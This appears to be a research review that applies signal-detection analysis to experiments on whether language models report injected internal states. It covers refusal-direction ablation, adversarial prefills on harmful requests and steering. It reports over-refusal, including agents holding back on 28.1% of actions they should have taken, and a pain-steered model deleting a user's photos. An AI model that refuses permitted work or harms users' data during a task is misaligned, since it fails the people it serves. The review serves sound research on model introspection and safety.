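| Functional counterpart | Says that something in the model plays the same role as the human state | Says that the model is an AI and, unlike humans, can't have the state |
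| Emotive voice | Expresses surprise, awe or delight | Is competent but flat |
| Hedging | Is tentative | Is firm, whether it affirms or denies |
| Random pairs | Ordinary preferred answers | Ordinary rejected answers |

The emotive and hedging sets test whether the style of an answer matters more than its content. In the hedging set, the researchers balanced firm yeses and firm noes among the rejected answers so that the training would favour neither. The random pairs test whether further preference training of any kind is enough.

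The two affirming sets gave the most consistent gains. At strength 2, training on functional counterparts increased hits minus false alarms in all five models, and training on internal states did so in every model except Ministral-8B. Both sets raised hits and kept false alarms near zero. Emotive training also produced more yes answers to injections, but false alarms rose sharply. Hedging had no effect. Gains were largest in Gemma3-27B and Qwen2.5-14B and smallest in Olmo, much as they were after refusal ablation.

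SFT on the preferred answers from the same data did not work, because the models often began to report injections indiscriminately. It had also failed in the earlier experiments on Olmo.

The functional-counterpart set succeeded even though its preferred answers still say that the model doesn't feel things as humans do. So a model may not have to claim human-like experience to report more injections, and a developer could change how the model answers questions about its computation without training it to say it is conscious. But removing a denial is not always enough to make a model identify an injected state. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, an added component removed Qwen2.5-7B's trained denial of feelings but did not lead the model to name an injected pain state.

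The researchers conclude from these results that the denial of internal states "acquired during refusal training suppresses true detection". The preference experiment supports part of this, since training against denial produced more correct reports. It does not show that the models learned denial from refusal examples, and the large differences in DenialBench suggest that developers can train denial separately from refusal. The refusal ablation results connect denial to refusal more directly, because the researchers chose the direction using only harmful and harmless requests.

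Near-zero false alarms don't show that affirming training improved sensitivity either. When the threshold is very high, it can fall a long way before false alarms become noticeable. With sensitivity ($d'$) fixed at 1.8, for example, a model's hit rate could rise from 11% to 30% while its false alarm rate rose only from about 0.1% to 1%.

### Did the threshold move, or the sensitivity?

The refusal ablation results for Gemma3-27B include both hits and false alarms, which allows a rough calculation of $d'$ and the criterion ($c$). The paper does not report either value, so the figures that follow are calculated from its published rates.

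For the ablated copy, a hit rate of 63.8% and a false-alarm rate of 7.3% give

$$d' = 0.35 + 1.45 \approx 1.81, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.35 - 1.45) \approx 0.55$$

The copy with refusal removed detects injections fairly well and leans moderately towards answering no. If refusal affects only the threshold, the original model has the same $d'$ of 1.81, and its criterion must be about 2.14 to give a hit rate of 10.8%. At that criterion, it would produce false alarms on 0.12% of control trials, or about one in 860. There would be a 70% chance of seeing no false alarms in 300 control trials.

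A pure change in threshold fits the published rates. Whether it fits better than a change in sensitivity depends on how many control trials produced the 0%. The paper's description of its trials gives 100 injected trials for each concept but no number for the controls. The most obvious guess is that there were also 100 controls, but this can't be true for the ablated copy, because 7.3% can't come from exactly 100 trials.

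The usual correction for zero false alarms depends on the number of control trials, which is missing. The table shows how the original model's estimated sensitivity changes with that number. Its last two columns give the chance of seeing no false alarms if refusal only raised the threshold, and if it instead made the model give a stock denial on a fixed share of trials, whatever the evidence.

| Control trials, all without a false alarm | Estimated d′ of the original model | Chance if only the threshold was higher | Chance if stock denials ignored the evidence |
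|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.34 | 89% | 29% |
| 430 | 1.81 | 61% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 31% | Below 0.01% |
| 5,000 | 2.48 | 0.3% | Below 0.01% |

The same published rates can support opposite conclusions about how removing refusal affects sensitivity, depending on the number of control trials. The ablated copy's $d'$ is 1.81, so removing refusal seems to raise sensitivity if there were fewer than about 430 control trials and lower it if there were more. The copy's $d'$ is also uncertain. With around 100 control trials, its true false-alarm rate could be from about 3% to 14%, and its $d'$ from about 1.4 to 2.2.

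A vision-language experiment in *Did I See It or Think It?* suggests that the true false-alarm rate is small but not zero. This same model, with its refusal intact, gave three false alarms in 972 control trials, or 0.3%. If that were also its rate in the text experiment, its $d'$ would be about 1.5, and removing refusal would have improved sensitivity somewhat. But the prompt in the vision-language experiment also included a question about an image, and the researchers scaled the injections differently, so the rate may not apply to the text experiment.

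#### A stock denial is not the same as a high threshold

Suppose the original model weighs the evidence just as the ablated copy does, but gives a stock denial on 83% of trials regardless of the evidence. Its hits would fall from 63.8% to 10.8%, and its false alarms from 7.3% to 1.2%. The standard formulas would give a $d'$ of about 1.0. A researcher would conclude that refusal had weakened detection, although the original model detected injections as well as the ablated copy and differed only in its answers.

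In a strict version of trained denial, the model would give a stock denial on most trials at random, regardless of its internal state. A few hundred control trials without a false alarm would count heavily against this. Stronger injections already provide some evidence against it. At strength 4, the original Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought on all 100 trials with the garlic vector, which would be virtually impossible if it were denying at random on most trials. The model stops denying when the disturbance is large and of the right kind, as it would if it had a threshold for reporting.

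The wide variation between concepts also makes the threshold explanation more plausible. If the evidence on injected trials is twice as variable as on control trials, a change in threshold that takes hits from 63.8% to 10.8% would reduce false alarms from 7.3% to about two in a million, so even a very large experiment would probably produce none. The ordinary formula would then give a higher $d'$ for the original model even if removing refusal had not damaged detection.

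The paper's interpretation is that refusal mechanisms "inhibit true detection" and also reduce false positives. If "true detection" means the hit rate, a raised threshold would have that effect. But the rates do not show that refusal reduces the network's ability to tell injected trials from control trials. Hits minus false alarms rose from 10.8 to 56.5 points when refusal was removed, but a lower threshold alone would produce nearly all of that increase.

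Researchers could test whether refusal changes only the threshold by using the "Yes" and "No" scores from the five-model replication as a graded measure of confidence. With several hundred control trials instead of ten, they could draw a full ROC curve for each model before and after ablation. If the two curves coincided, ablation would have changed only the threshold. Counting false alarms would take more trials. If only the threshold differs and the two distributions are equally wide, the original model would need about 2,600 control trials for a 95% chance of producing even one false alarm.

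## Results that a raised threshold does not explain

Removing refusal from Gemma3-27B changed its answers much as a lower threshold would. Other results fit the threshold account less well. Some suggest that a yes answer may not be evidence of detection. In others, a model's activations carry a clear trace of a disturbance, but the model never reports it, even after training removes its usual denials. Removing refusal also makes models worse at disowning an answer that someone else began for them.

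### Do injections push every no towards yes?

An injection might make a model say yes without the model detecting anything. The physicist Victor Godet raised this objection in *Introspection or confusion?*, arguing that an injection confuses the model and makes it less sure of all its answers, including a firm no. He concluded that the whole effect in small models was this kind of noise, but that the experiments had no bearing on larger ones. If the objection holds, the hit rate measures how easily a model gets confused, and it makes little sense to ask how high the model's threshold is.

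In *Introspection or entropy?* (2026), Sridharan injected 50 concepts into 14 open models from five families, at seven depths and five strengths. The models were asked either a detection question, about whether they had detected an injected thought, or a factual question such as "Is the Earth flat?" Sridharan measured how far the injection moved the gap between the logits for yes and no. Averaged over the models, the shifts for the two kinds of question differed by only 0.013 logits (95% interval −0.138 to 0.163), but individual models showed large differences. In Qwen-1.7B, the injection moved answers to the detection question 4.14 logits further towards yes than answers to the factual questions, while in Qwen-32B it moved them 2.83 logits less.

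How far an injection shifted an answer depended mainly on how firm the answer had been beforehand. Firm noes moved towards yes, and when Sridharan reversed the factual questions ("Is the Earth round?"), firm yeses tended to move towards no. Injections therefore seem to pull answers towards uncertainty rather than towards yes. This pattern is clear across questions but not within every model. Injections made Qwen-14B more likely to answer that a trial was a control.

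Lindsey had already asked unrelated questions during injections and found no increase in yes answers. Sridharan replies that counting answers can miss a shift in the logits. Suppose an injection raises the logit of yes relative to no by four on every question. On a question where this difference starts at −10, it rises to −6, and the probability of yes rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, which an experimenter would not notice. If the difference starts at −2 on the question about injected thoughts, the same shift raises the probability from 12% to 88%.

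Confusion that pulls a model towards uncertainty can raise its probability of answering yes to one half at most. Gemma3-27B reported the garlic vector on all 100 trials at the higher strength, and the copy without refusal reported 64% of all injections. Confusion alone can't produce those rates, though a separate push towards yes could.

Researchers also disagree about when the injection should stop. Sridharan left it running while the model answered. The researchers who found the fading signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B objected that this adds noise to the answer and makes the concept's name more likely at every word. They had switched the injection off before they asked, and the model could still pick the concept from a list. However, their own summary, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, reports that the model could shift towards yes without accurate information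 about introspection. Vague, incorrect and even poetic prompts about resonance and echoes had similar effects. Such prompts may work partly by making a yes acceptable, which would be a change of threshold.

A better way to avoid the problem is to ask where the injection was, as in the ten-word task. In *Introspection via localization*, Godet injected a vector into one of several sentences and asked the model which one. Accuracy was at chance for weak injections, rose with strength, and fell again for very strong injections. When Godet instead asked "Which sentence do you prefer?", the model chose the injected sentence no more often than chance, so the injection did not simply make the model pick that sentence whatever the question.

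The result changed Godet's mind. Godet now suspects that models detect the injection but have trouble putting it into words, and that they are unwilling to admit they can introspect. This is close to the threshold hypothesis. But a model could also find the right sentence because the injection makes that sentence read oddly, without registering that anything has happened inside the network. Ferrara cites work in which models could not reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to their input. Localization is therefore better evidence against the objection about yes answers than for introspection.

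### Detecting something without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, has the most thorough set of control questions. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen's detection rate ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent answers, depending on the layer, and Llama's ranged from 4.3% to 31.7%.

They first repeated Lindsey's control with 20 unrelated questions, each asked in 750 injected trials. Among the questions Qwen normally answers no to, only "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" drew many yeses, at 22.7%. Qwen is the model that most often guesses "apple" when it names the wrong concept. In Llama, only a question about whether snakes have eyelids stood out, at 11.2%. Neither model showed a general tilt towards yes.

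Results differed for questions that resembled the injection prompt. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had any. With a strong injection at layer 30, it said yes 29% of the time. They also asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, and it said yes in 16.3% of coherent trials at the same setting. When they showed the models a transcript about another model and asked whether that model had received an injection, the models said yes as often at many layers as they did to the original question, although they had no evidence either way.

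These controls lower the estimate of sensitivity. With Qwen's best detection rate of 53.9% and no false alarms in 30 undisturbed trials, $d'$ is about 2.2. If the false-alarm rate is instead the 29% of trials in which Qwen answered yes to the control question about hands, $d'$ is about 0.65. The comparison is rough, because the 53.9% is an average over several strengths and the 29% comes from the strongest. Still, it suggests that much of what looks like good detection may be a readiness to accept strange claims while an injection is running. At the layers chosen for closer study, however, the question about injected thoughts drew more yeses than any control question.

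In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated the higher yes rate for questions about the model itself than for questions about another model as evidence of direct access to internal states. They withdrew that interpretation after they found that the prompt about the other model was much longer. Equally long prompts about the model itself lowered the yes rate about as much. Shortening the prompt about another model raised the yes rate, though it often stayed below the rate for the model itself.

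Even where Qwen did seem to detect an injection, it mostly couldn't say what the concept was. At no layer did it name the concept correctly on more than 13.9% of trials. Three further experiments suggest that a correct name usually comes from the continuing injection rather than from the detection:

- When the injection stopped at the end of the question, the detection rate barely changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often for injections in later layers.
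- When the experimenters put the concept's name in the model's earlier turn, in place of "Ok", correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. False alarms stayed at zero.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer. Correct names came later, after about 15 to 43 words, as though the injection needed time to displace the default guess.

Sridharan's results agree on this point. When the prompt asked about an injected thought of oceans, injecting "masquerades" shifted the models towards answering yes about as much as injecting "oceans" did. This is evidence against the models having access to the content of an injection, but a model that detects only that something is wrong would give the same result.

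Lindsey's scoring requires a model to both detect an unusual internal state and name its content. A lower threshold could lead a model to report a detection it would otherwise have withheld, but it couldn't help the model name the content if the detection mechanism never identified it. A model that scores badly on "detects and names" may therefore have an ordinary threshold and no access to the content.

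#### The failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B

This also helps explain a conflict between two tests of the same model. A separate attempt to repeat Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B found no full successes, by Lindsey's definition, in 400 injected trials and no false alarms in 80 control trials. Weak injections left the text coherent but without the concept, and strong ones produced the concept in gibberish. The experimenter tentatively concluded that this kind of introspection depends on something in Anthropic's post-training.

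The two results conflict less than they seem to. The failed replication mainly used layer 84 of 126. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30, and at layer 80 Llama named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent answers. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes, with a 6% chance of none. The replication also used only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and a compressed version of the model. Its failure shows that the effect is fragile but is weak evidence about post-training, since an open model from another developer does report injections under other conditions.

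### Eight models whose answers carry no signal

Models that give no useful report are a more serious challenge to the raised-threshold explanation. Ferrara took more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. In the largest set of paired trials, the models' answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of about 0.5007, which is no better than guessing. The answers did not improve when Ferrara altered attention heads or individual features instead of the residual stream, or moved the change from layer 8 to layer 31.

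The models' activations did contain information about whether a run had been altered. Probes at the altered layer identified altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 75.0% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes deeper in both networks made no errors on 48 test cases. Ferrara then trained a copy of Qwen to report one kind of alteration, in which a random pattern replaced the activations of the first three tokens. On 100 patterns it had not seen, the copy reported every alteration and raised no false alarms ($d'$ = 5.15). This shows that the scoring could detect accurate reports and that a model of this size could learn to produce them.

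A high threshold could produce the same result in Qwen, one of the untrained models. On every trial with a usable answer (94 altered and 96 unaltered), Qwen said that nothing had changed. An answer that never varies can't be used to measure sensitivity, because all the evidence might lie below the threshold. Qwen's stated confidence did vary, averaging 0.620 on altered trials and 0.858 on unaltered ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647.

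That corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.5. With a threshold that gave 1% false alarms, Qwen should still have reported about three or four of the 94 alterations. At 0.1% false alarms, it would have reported about one in 200, so no reports in 94 would be unsurprising. A very high threshold could therefore hide weak detection in this model.

The confidence result was the largest of eight estimates, and Ferrara did not correct for having selected it. Lower confidence might also reflect the general uncertainty that Sridharan found, rather than detection of the altered computation. To tell these apart, an experimenter could alter Qwen's computation and ask for its confidence in an unrelated fact. If that confidence fell just as much, there would be no unreported detection for a lower threshold to reveal.

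A raised threshold can't hide detection in models that often report a change and often report none. Phi-4 reported a change on about 30% of altered trials and slightly more often on unaltered ones, so its threshold lies well within the range of its evidence. If Phi-4 detected alterations as well as Qwen's confidence suggests Qwen does, it should have reported about 52% of them.

Mistral had the opposite bias to Qwen. In the smaller experiment, it said yes to about 95% of altered trials and 90% of unaltered ones, but the difference shrank to about 0.2 percentage points in 3,646 further pairs. A probe could identify the altered runs, so the information was in the network, but Mistral's answers didn't follow it even though the model readily said yes. This makes Mistral a good example of a missing path between a model's internal information and its answers.

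Ferrara's interventions differ from concept injection, so a model's failure to report them does not show that it would fail to report every kind of change. In the broader tests, Ferrara blanked out part of the residual stream, weakened an attention head or suppressed a feature. Removing activity may be harder to notice than adding a strong concept. Phi-4 answered yes on 58.0% of trials with an added random direction, about twice its rate for the intended alterations. This may be weak detection of added activity or another case of a bias towards answering yes. Ferrara interprets it as a response to disturbance in general.

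The result also depends on how unreadable answers are scored. An alteration sometimes made an answer unreadable, and Ferrara left those trials out of the main analysis. Counting them as no evidence of detection moved $d'$ from 0.004 to −0.122, but neither choice gave a positive result.

### An injected pain state and the removal of denial

If models fail to report their states mainly because training has taught them to deny having any, removing the denial should help them report those states. *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, also by Ferrara, tested this with a direction that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added the direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. The model could choose pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional content, or nothing.

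The injected direction clearly affects behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B was offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it never deleted the photographs in undisturbed trials. It deleted them in 29% of trials with a sadness direction and 80% with the pain direction. In the main self-report experiment, the same model reported no change all 17,640 times.

An injection changes the text of a model's answer, so the model could work out its state by rereading what it wrote. Ferrara therefore asked the same question about the same transcript with the injection removed. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models did not name pain in 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In the remaining combination, Llama-3.1-8B named it on 4 of 120 trials with the injection and 3 of 120 from the text alone.

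Ferrara repeated the tests with an adapter, a small set of added weights, that earlier researchers had trained to stop Qwen denying feelings. When asked about injected patterns, the original Qwen2.5-7B never chose "a pattern with no emotional character". With the adapter, it chose that answer on 90 to 96% of trials in every condition, including those with no injection, and it never named pain. The model went from almost never reporting something to almost always doing so, but its reports were no more informative.

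This result reflects a lower threshold with little detection behind it. By contrast, when experiments used DPO to train five models against denial, hits rose and false alarms stayed near zero. Removing a denial can therefore leave the model with a different stock answer. Because the training, questions and injected states all differed, the comparison can't establish which method is better. The adapter took Qwen from one extreme to the other, so the yes-or-no rates might miss a little detection at thresholds in between. The choice of category is a better guide here, and it gave no sign of pain either.

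The models' probabilities also do not reveal a hidden report of pain. If such a report were just below the threshold, injecting pain should raise the probability of the "pain" option even when the model chose another one. In one test with eleven options, injecting pain left the log-probability of "pain" almost unchanged in Llama (−0.01), while injecting joy and ocean raised the log-probabilities of their own options by 1.06 and 2.22. In Qwen2.5-7B, injecting pain raised the log-probability of its option by 0.86, but injecting a random direction raised that of its own option, "something unusual", by 1.58. A probe could still identify the injected state at the last layer of both models, with 99.5% accuracy in Llama and 84% in Qwen.

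#### Asking while the state is present

In these tests, Ferrara injected nothing into the question or the report. A person might find it easier to describe a pain while it lasts, so Ferrara repeated the experiment with the direction active throughout. At about the strength earlier researchers had used to change behaviour, the five versions of the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports.

At a higher injection strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports. But when Ferrara asked it to judge the tone of a neutral passage written by someone else, under the same injection, it named pain 38.3% of the time. The injection was affecting Llama's judgements about emotion in general. Without that control, an experimenter might have mistaken the 37.8% for successful reporting.

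Adding the pain direction can also make a model less likely to report a change. In a variant of the button task, Ferrara asked Qwen2.5-7B about its state after it had chosen. The model reported a change in 10.4% of cases when it had only the transcript and in 3.8% when the pain direction was added back, whereas a bias towards answering yes would have raised the rate.

#### What a trained reporter learns

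Ferrara also trained models to report the injected states, using transcripts whose words were identical in every condition. After training, the models named pain, sadness and fear correctly on every held-out task. However, when trained on six directions and tested on five others, Llama never named the new states correctly, and Qwen did so at most 6% of the time under the wording used in training. Qwen always called sadness "pain", which was the trained direction closest to it.

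The models did not name the new states, as they should have if training had only removed a general reluctance to report. Training seems instead to have taught them to report the states in the training data. Ferrara's experiment can't rule out that the models might have learned something more general, which the training then restricted to six labels. Either way, successful training does not show that the original model could already report these states and was suppressing the reports.

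Refusal could still be involved, even though the pain direction overlaps only slightly with a direction that separates requests models commonly decline from harmless ones (a cosine of at most 0.05 in Llama and 0.10 in Qwen2.5-7B). Ferrara did not check that this second direction controls refusal, and did not remove it from the models. Ablating refusal and then asking the same questions would test this directly. The silence is also selective. In 6 of 20 comparisons, models named injected sadness or fear in themselves more often than in the neutral passage, which a general ban on reporting feelings would not easily explain.

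### When refusal is the source of the signal

In the experiments described so far, refusal could only hinder a correct report. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, by Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, describes a case where refusal helps. They tested whether ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters could recognise an answer that an attacker had begun for them. They gave the models 1,085 harmful requests, and in one condition they wrote the opening of the answer themselves so that the model would continue it instead of refusing. Then they asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

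On average, the models claimed to have meant the answer 25.3% of the time when the forced opening had changed whether they refused. Nguyen and colleagues measure recognition as the difference between how often a model claims its ordinary answers and how often it claims the forced ones. Qwen3-14B did best, with a difference of 74.1 percentage points, but it still claimed 12.7% of the forced answers. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little recognition, and some claimed forced answers more often than ordinary ones.

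In signal detection terms, disowning a forced answer is a hit and disowning an ordinary one is a false alarm. Qwen3-14B had a hit rate of about 87% and a false-alarm rate of about 13%, so its $d'$ was about 2.3. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the refusal direction from six of the larger models, the difference in claim rates fell to nearly zero, so $d'$ must have fallen too. The same kind of ablation had increased correct reports of injected concepts in Gemma3-27B.

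The models' explanations suggest why removing refusal reduced recognition. When they disowned an answer, they mostly said that it broke their safety rules or that they would normally refuse. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with what it would have done. Removing refusal takes away that comparison, and no change of threshold could make up for the loss. The task also depends on more than refusal, since removing random directions reduced recognition in most cases too.

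Ablating refusal changes the task as well as the model. Without refusal, the model would often answer the harmful request anyway, so a forced answer no longer differs much from one of its own. If it then says that it meant the answer, it may be describing its new dispositions fairly accurately. Before the ablation, a reader could often guess which answers were forced because those were harmful and the ordinary ones were refusals. The experiment shows that recognising this kind of attack depends on refusal, but not that refusal supports access to internal states more generally.

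Recognition also depends on the question. When asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the Qwen models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters said no almost every time, whether or not the opening had been forced. Yet Qwen3-14B could tell answers with forced openings from those without when asked a different question. As with Qwen2.5-7B's answers to Ferrara, the model may have evidence that its constant no hides. But the models kept saying no even when the researchers gave them a gullible, self-doubting persona, so a simple change of tone doesn't move this threshold.

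### Which failures a lower threshold could fix

A high threshold is a good explanation when a graded measure, such as confidence or the probability of yes, separates disturbed from undisturbed trials better than the model's answers do. If a probe separates them but no graded output does, the model probably lacks a path from the internal state to its words. If removing refusal eliminates the difference between the two kinds of trial, the report depends on refusal.

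| Case | Evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Injected concepts in Gemma3-27B | Removing refusal raises hits much more than false alarms | Mostly a high threshold |
| Altered computation in Qwen2.5-7B | The answer never varies, but confidence does | Possibly a very high threshold, or general uncertainty |
| Altered computation in Mistral-7B | A probe succeeds, and the model says yes to nearly everything | A missing path |
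| Names of concepts in Qwen3-235B | The model detects many injections but seldom names them | A missing path for content |
| Injected pain in Llama and Qwen2.5 | Probes succeed, but removing the denial does not produce a correct report | A missing path |
| Forced openings in six models | Removing refusal ends recognition | A report that depends on refusal |

The fading signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B falls between the first two explanations. The model has a path, because a yes becomes likely in its later layers, but much of the signal disappears in the last two or three. Lowering the threshold at the output would recover some reports but cause more false alarms, while keeping the signal intact through the last layers would recover them without adding false alarms.

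## Over-refusal, and whether models can report conflict over a request

For years, researchers have measured how dangerous a request must look before a chat model refuses it. Harmlessness training directly affects this threshold, which is different from the threshold for reporting internal states. A model whose refusal threshold is too low over-refuses, which means it turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. In signal detection terms, refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. Over-refusal is a poor measure of how reluctant a model is to report its internal states, because over-refusal is a false alarm while failing to report a state is a miss, and a model's threshold on one kind of question is a poor guide to its threshold on another.

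### How researchers measure over-refusal

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. In one pair, the safe question is about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program) and the unsafe one is about how to kill a person. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it wouldn't explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. An early Mistral model refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also answered some of the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe questions and all but one of the unsafe ones.

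Röttger and colleagues think over-refusing models react too strongly to particular words. If so, over-refusal is partly a problem of sensitivity. A model that responds to "kill" and ignores "Python process" can't distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones well, so at any threshold it will often refuse the harmless ones or comply with the harmful ones.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the method. A lightly safeguarded model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each one into harmless requests that sounded similar. Three other models voted on whether the rewrites were safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 safe prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts as a check. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard safe prompts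 and Llama 3.1 70B refused 3.0%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the hard set contains only prompts that several leading models had refused.

Cui and colleagues also used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to tell models to be helpful and safe. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate on toxic prompts by around 35 percentage points, from 62%, and on hard safe prompts by around 55 points, from 12.7%. By these figures, $d'$ stayed at about 1.4 while the criterion for refusing fell from about 0.4 to −1.2. The estimate is rough because the increases are approximate, but the instruction seems to have changed almost nothing except the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) scores refusals in the same way and reaches the conclusion in its title.

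### Rates in 2025 and 2026

Over-refusal has nearly disappeared from Anthropic's own tests. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests on sensitive subjects and Opus 4 refused 0.05%. The table shows the rates Anthropic published in September 2026 for the models with and without the claude.ai system prompt.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, alone | With system prompt | Refusals of benign requests, alone | With system prompt |
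|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Anthropic revises these tests between releases, so the two years aren't strictly comparable. In the 2026 results, the system prompt raised both rates for every model. If a harmless response counts as a hit, Opus 5 has a $d'$ of about 4.9 without the system prompt and 4.8 with it, while its criterion falls from 0.66 to 0.21. This is an approximation, because harmless responses include safe redirections as well as refusals. Still, current models seem to face the same trade-off as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they have much better sensitivity and therefore make far fewer errors.

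Harder requests give very different results. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave a range of models identical biology prompts and found refusal rates from 0.6%, for models such as Llama 3.3 70B, to 94.9%, for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether agents proceed with an action or hold back. The agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, but proceeded in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. These rates give a $d'$ of about 2.9, with a strong bias towards holding back.

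Refusals can also come from classifiers, separate systems that Anthropic uses to block risky exchanges with its Fable models. Anthropic gave the classifiers around Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin, accepting that they would block some benign uses. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks in one set of benchmarks to a weaker model. Fable 5 itself refused 0.01% of benign requests in Anthropic's test, so a high rate of blocked requests needn't mean that the model has a low threshold for refusing.

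Developers now also train models to have an adjustable refusal threshold. OpenAI's 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes training the model so that this threshold can become more conservative for users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk.

### Why over-refusal does not measure under-reporting

A model that over-refuses calls requests dangerous too readily, while one that under-reports doesn't report unusual internal states readily enough. Harmlessness training should reduce both kinds of statement if it makes models less likely to assert things in general, and increase both if it makes them more likely to raise alarms.

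The two errors can occur together if training moves each answer towards whatever it rewarded as safe. The safe answer is a refusal when a request mentions killing, and a denial or disclaimer when a question is about inner thoughts. On this account, the size of each error depends on the examples a developer used for that kind of question, so one could be large and the other small.

Fable 5.1 is a possible example. It refused no benign requests in Anthropic's test without a system prompt. Yet in welfare interviews, the same underlying model nearly always warned that its positive answers might only reflect its training. This warning may be reasonable and isn't a denial, but nobody could have predicted it from the over-refusal rate.

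Refusal and reporting can still share some mechanisms. In Gemma3-27B, removing the refusal direction made the model less likely to refuse and more likely to report an injection. Changing refusal within a model can therefore change reporting too, but this doesn't mean the refusal rate can be used in place of measuring the reporting threshold.

### Is there one general caution setting?

If each model had a single level of caution, researchers could measure it on any convenient task. The best test of this idea comes from Dong and colleagues, who asked models whether a tool would help. Each question has an evidence score from −3 to +3, and the correct answer is yes only if the score is above zero. A model's threshold is the score at which its fitted rate of yes answers reaches one half.

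The study covered 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Among the models that answered without reasoning first, 21 had a well-determined threshold. It was above zero in 18 of them, so most of these models were too reluctant to recommend the tool. Size did not explain the differences. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, with the same number of parameters, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10.

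Within this test, models that approved more of the harmful actions also approved more of the useless ones (a rank correlation of 0.88). To see whether caution was also consistent across tests, Dong and colleagues compared 18 models on four other benchmarks. In these, models had to decide, for example, whether to call a software function or whether they had enough information to solve a problem.

| Benchmark | Correlation of sensitivity | Correlation of threshold |
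|---|---|---|
| BFCL | +0.70 | +0.51 |
| QuestBench | +0.69 | −0.02 |
| When2Call | +0.67 | −0.01 |
| When2Tool | +0.02 | +0.19 |

Sensitivity carried over to three of the four benchmarks, but the threshold did not carry over reliably to any. The +0.51 correlation on BFCL falls to +0.21 without three of the models. With only 18 models, a true correlation of up to about 0.45 could easily look like zero, so the data rule out a dominant caution setting but not a weak one.

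Qwen3.5-9B is conservative on the tool questions (+2.88) but leans towards calling a tool on When2Call ($c$ = −0.52). OLMo-2-13B shows the reverse pattern (−2.31 on the tool questions and +1.18 on When2Call), though it is poor at telling when a tool would help. Both belong to families that nearly always denied inner states in DenialBench, whereas their scores on the tool questions would have suggested opposite behaviour.

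#### Moving the threshold by steering and self-distillation

Dong and colleagues first steered models towards yes while they were running, about 60% of the way up the layers. On When2Call, this raised the older Mistral-Small-24B release's rate of calling a tool from 37% to 55% of examples and lowered its criterion from +0.39 to −0.13. The effect was much smaller in some other models.

They then made the change permanent by self-distillation, training an unsteered copy of each model to match the steered copy's next-word probabilities on 940 questions. They tested the trained copies on questions about other situations and tools.

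| Model | Threshold before | Threshold after | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +2.17 | +0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +3.47 | +0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

Sensitivity here means how steeply the rate of yes answers rises with the evidence score, not $d'$. None of the changes in sensitivity was significant. Imitating a copy steered in a random direction moved the threshold at most a fifth as far.

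However, the researchers chose a steering strength that moved the threshold a long way while keeping sensitivity close to its original value. The stable sensitivity is partly a result of that choice. Developers don't select harmlessness training this way, so it could easily move the threshold and reduce sensitivity at the same time.

The retrained models also became more willing to act or say yes on six other benchmarks, in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers scored. This is consistent with the near-zero correlations, because a model can start with a different threshold on each task and retraining can still shift them all. Harmlessness training could likewise raise many thresholds at once, and finished models would still show no correlation between their thresholds on different tasks.

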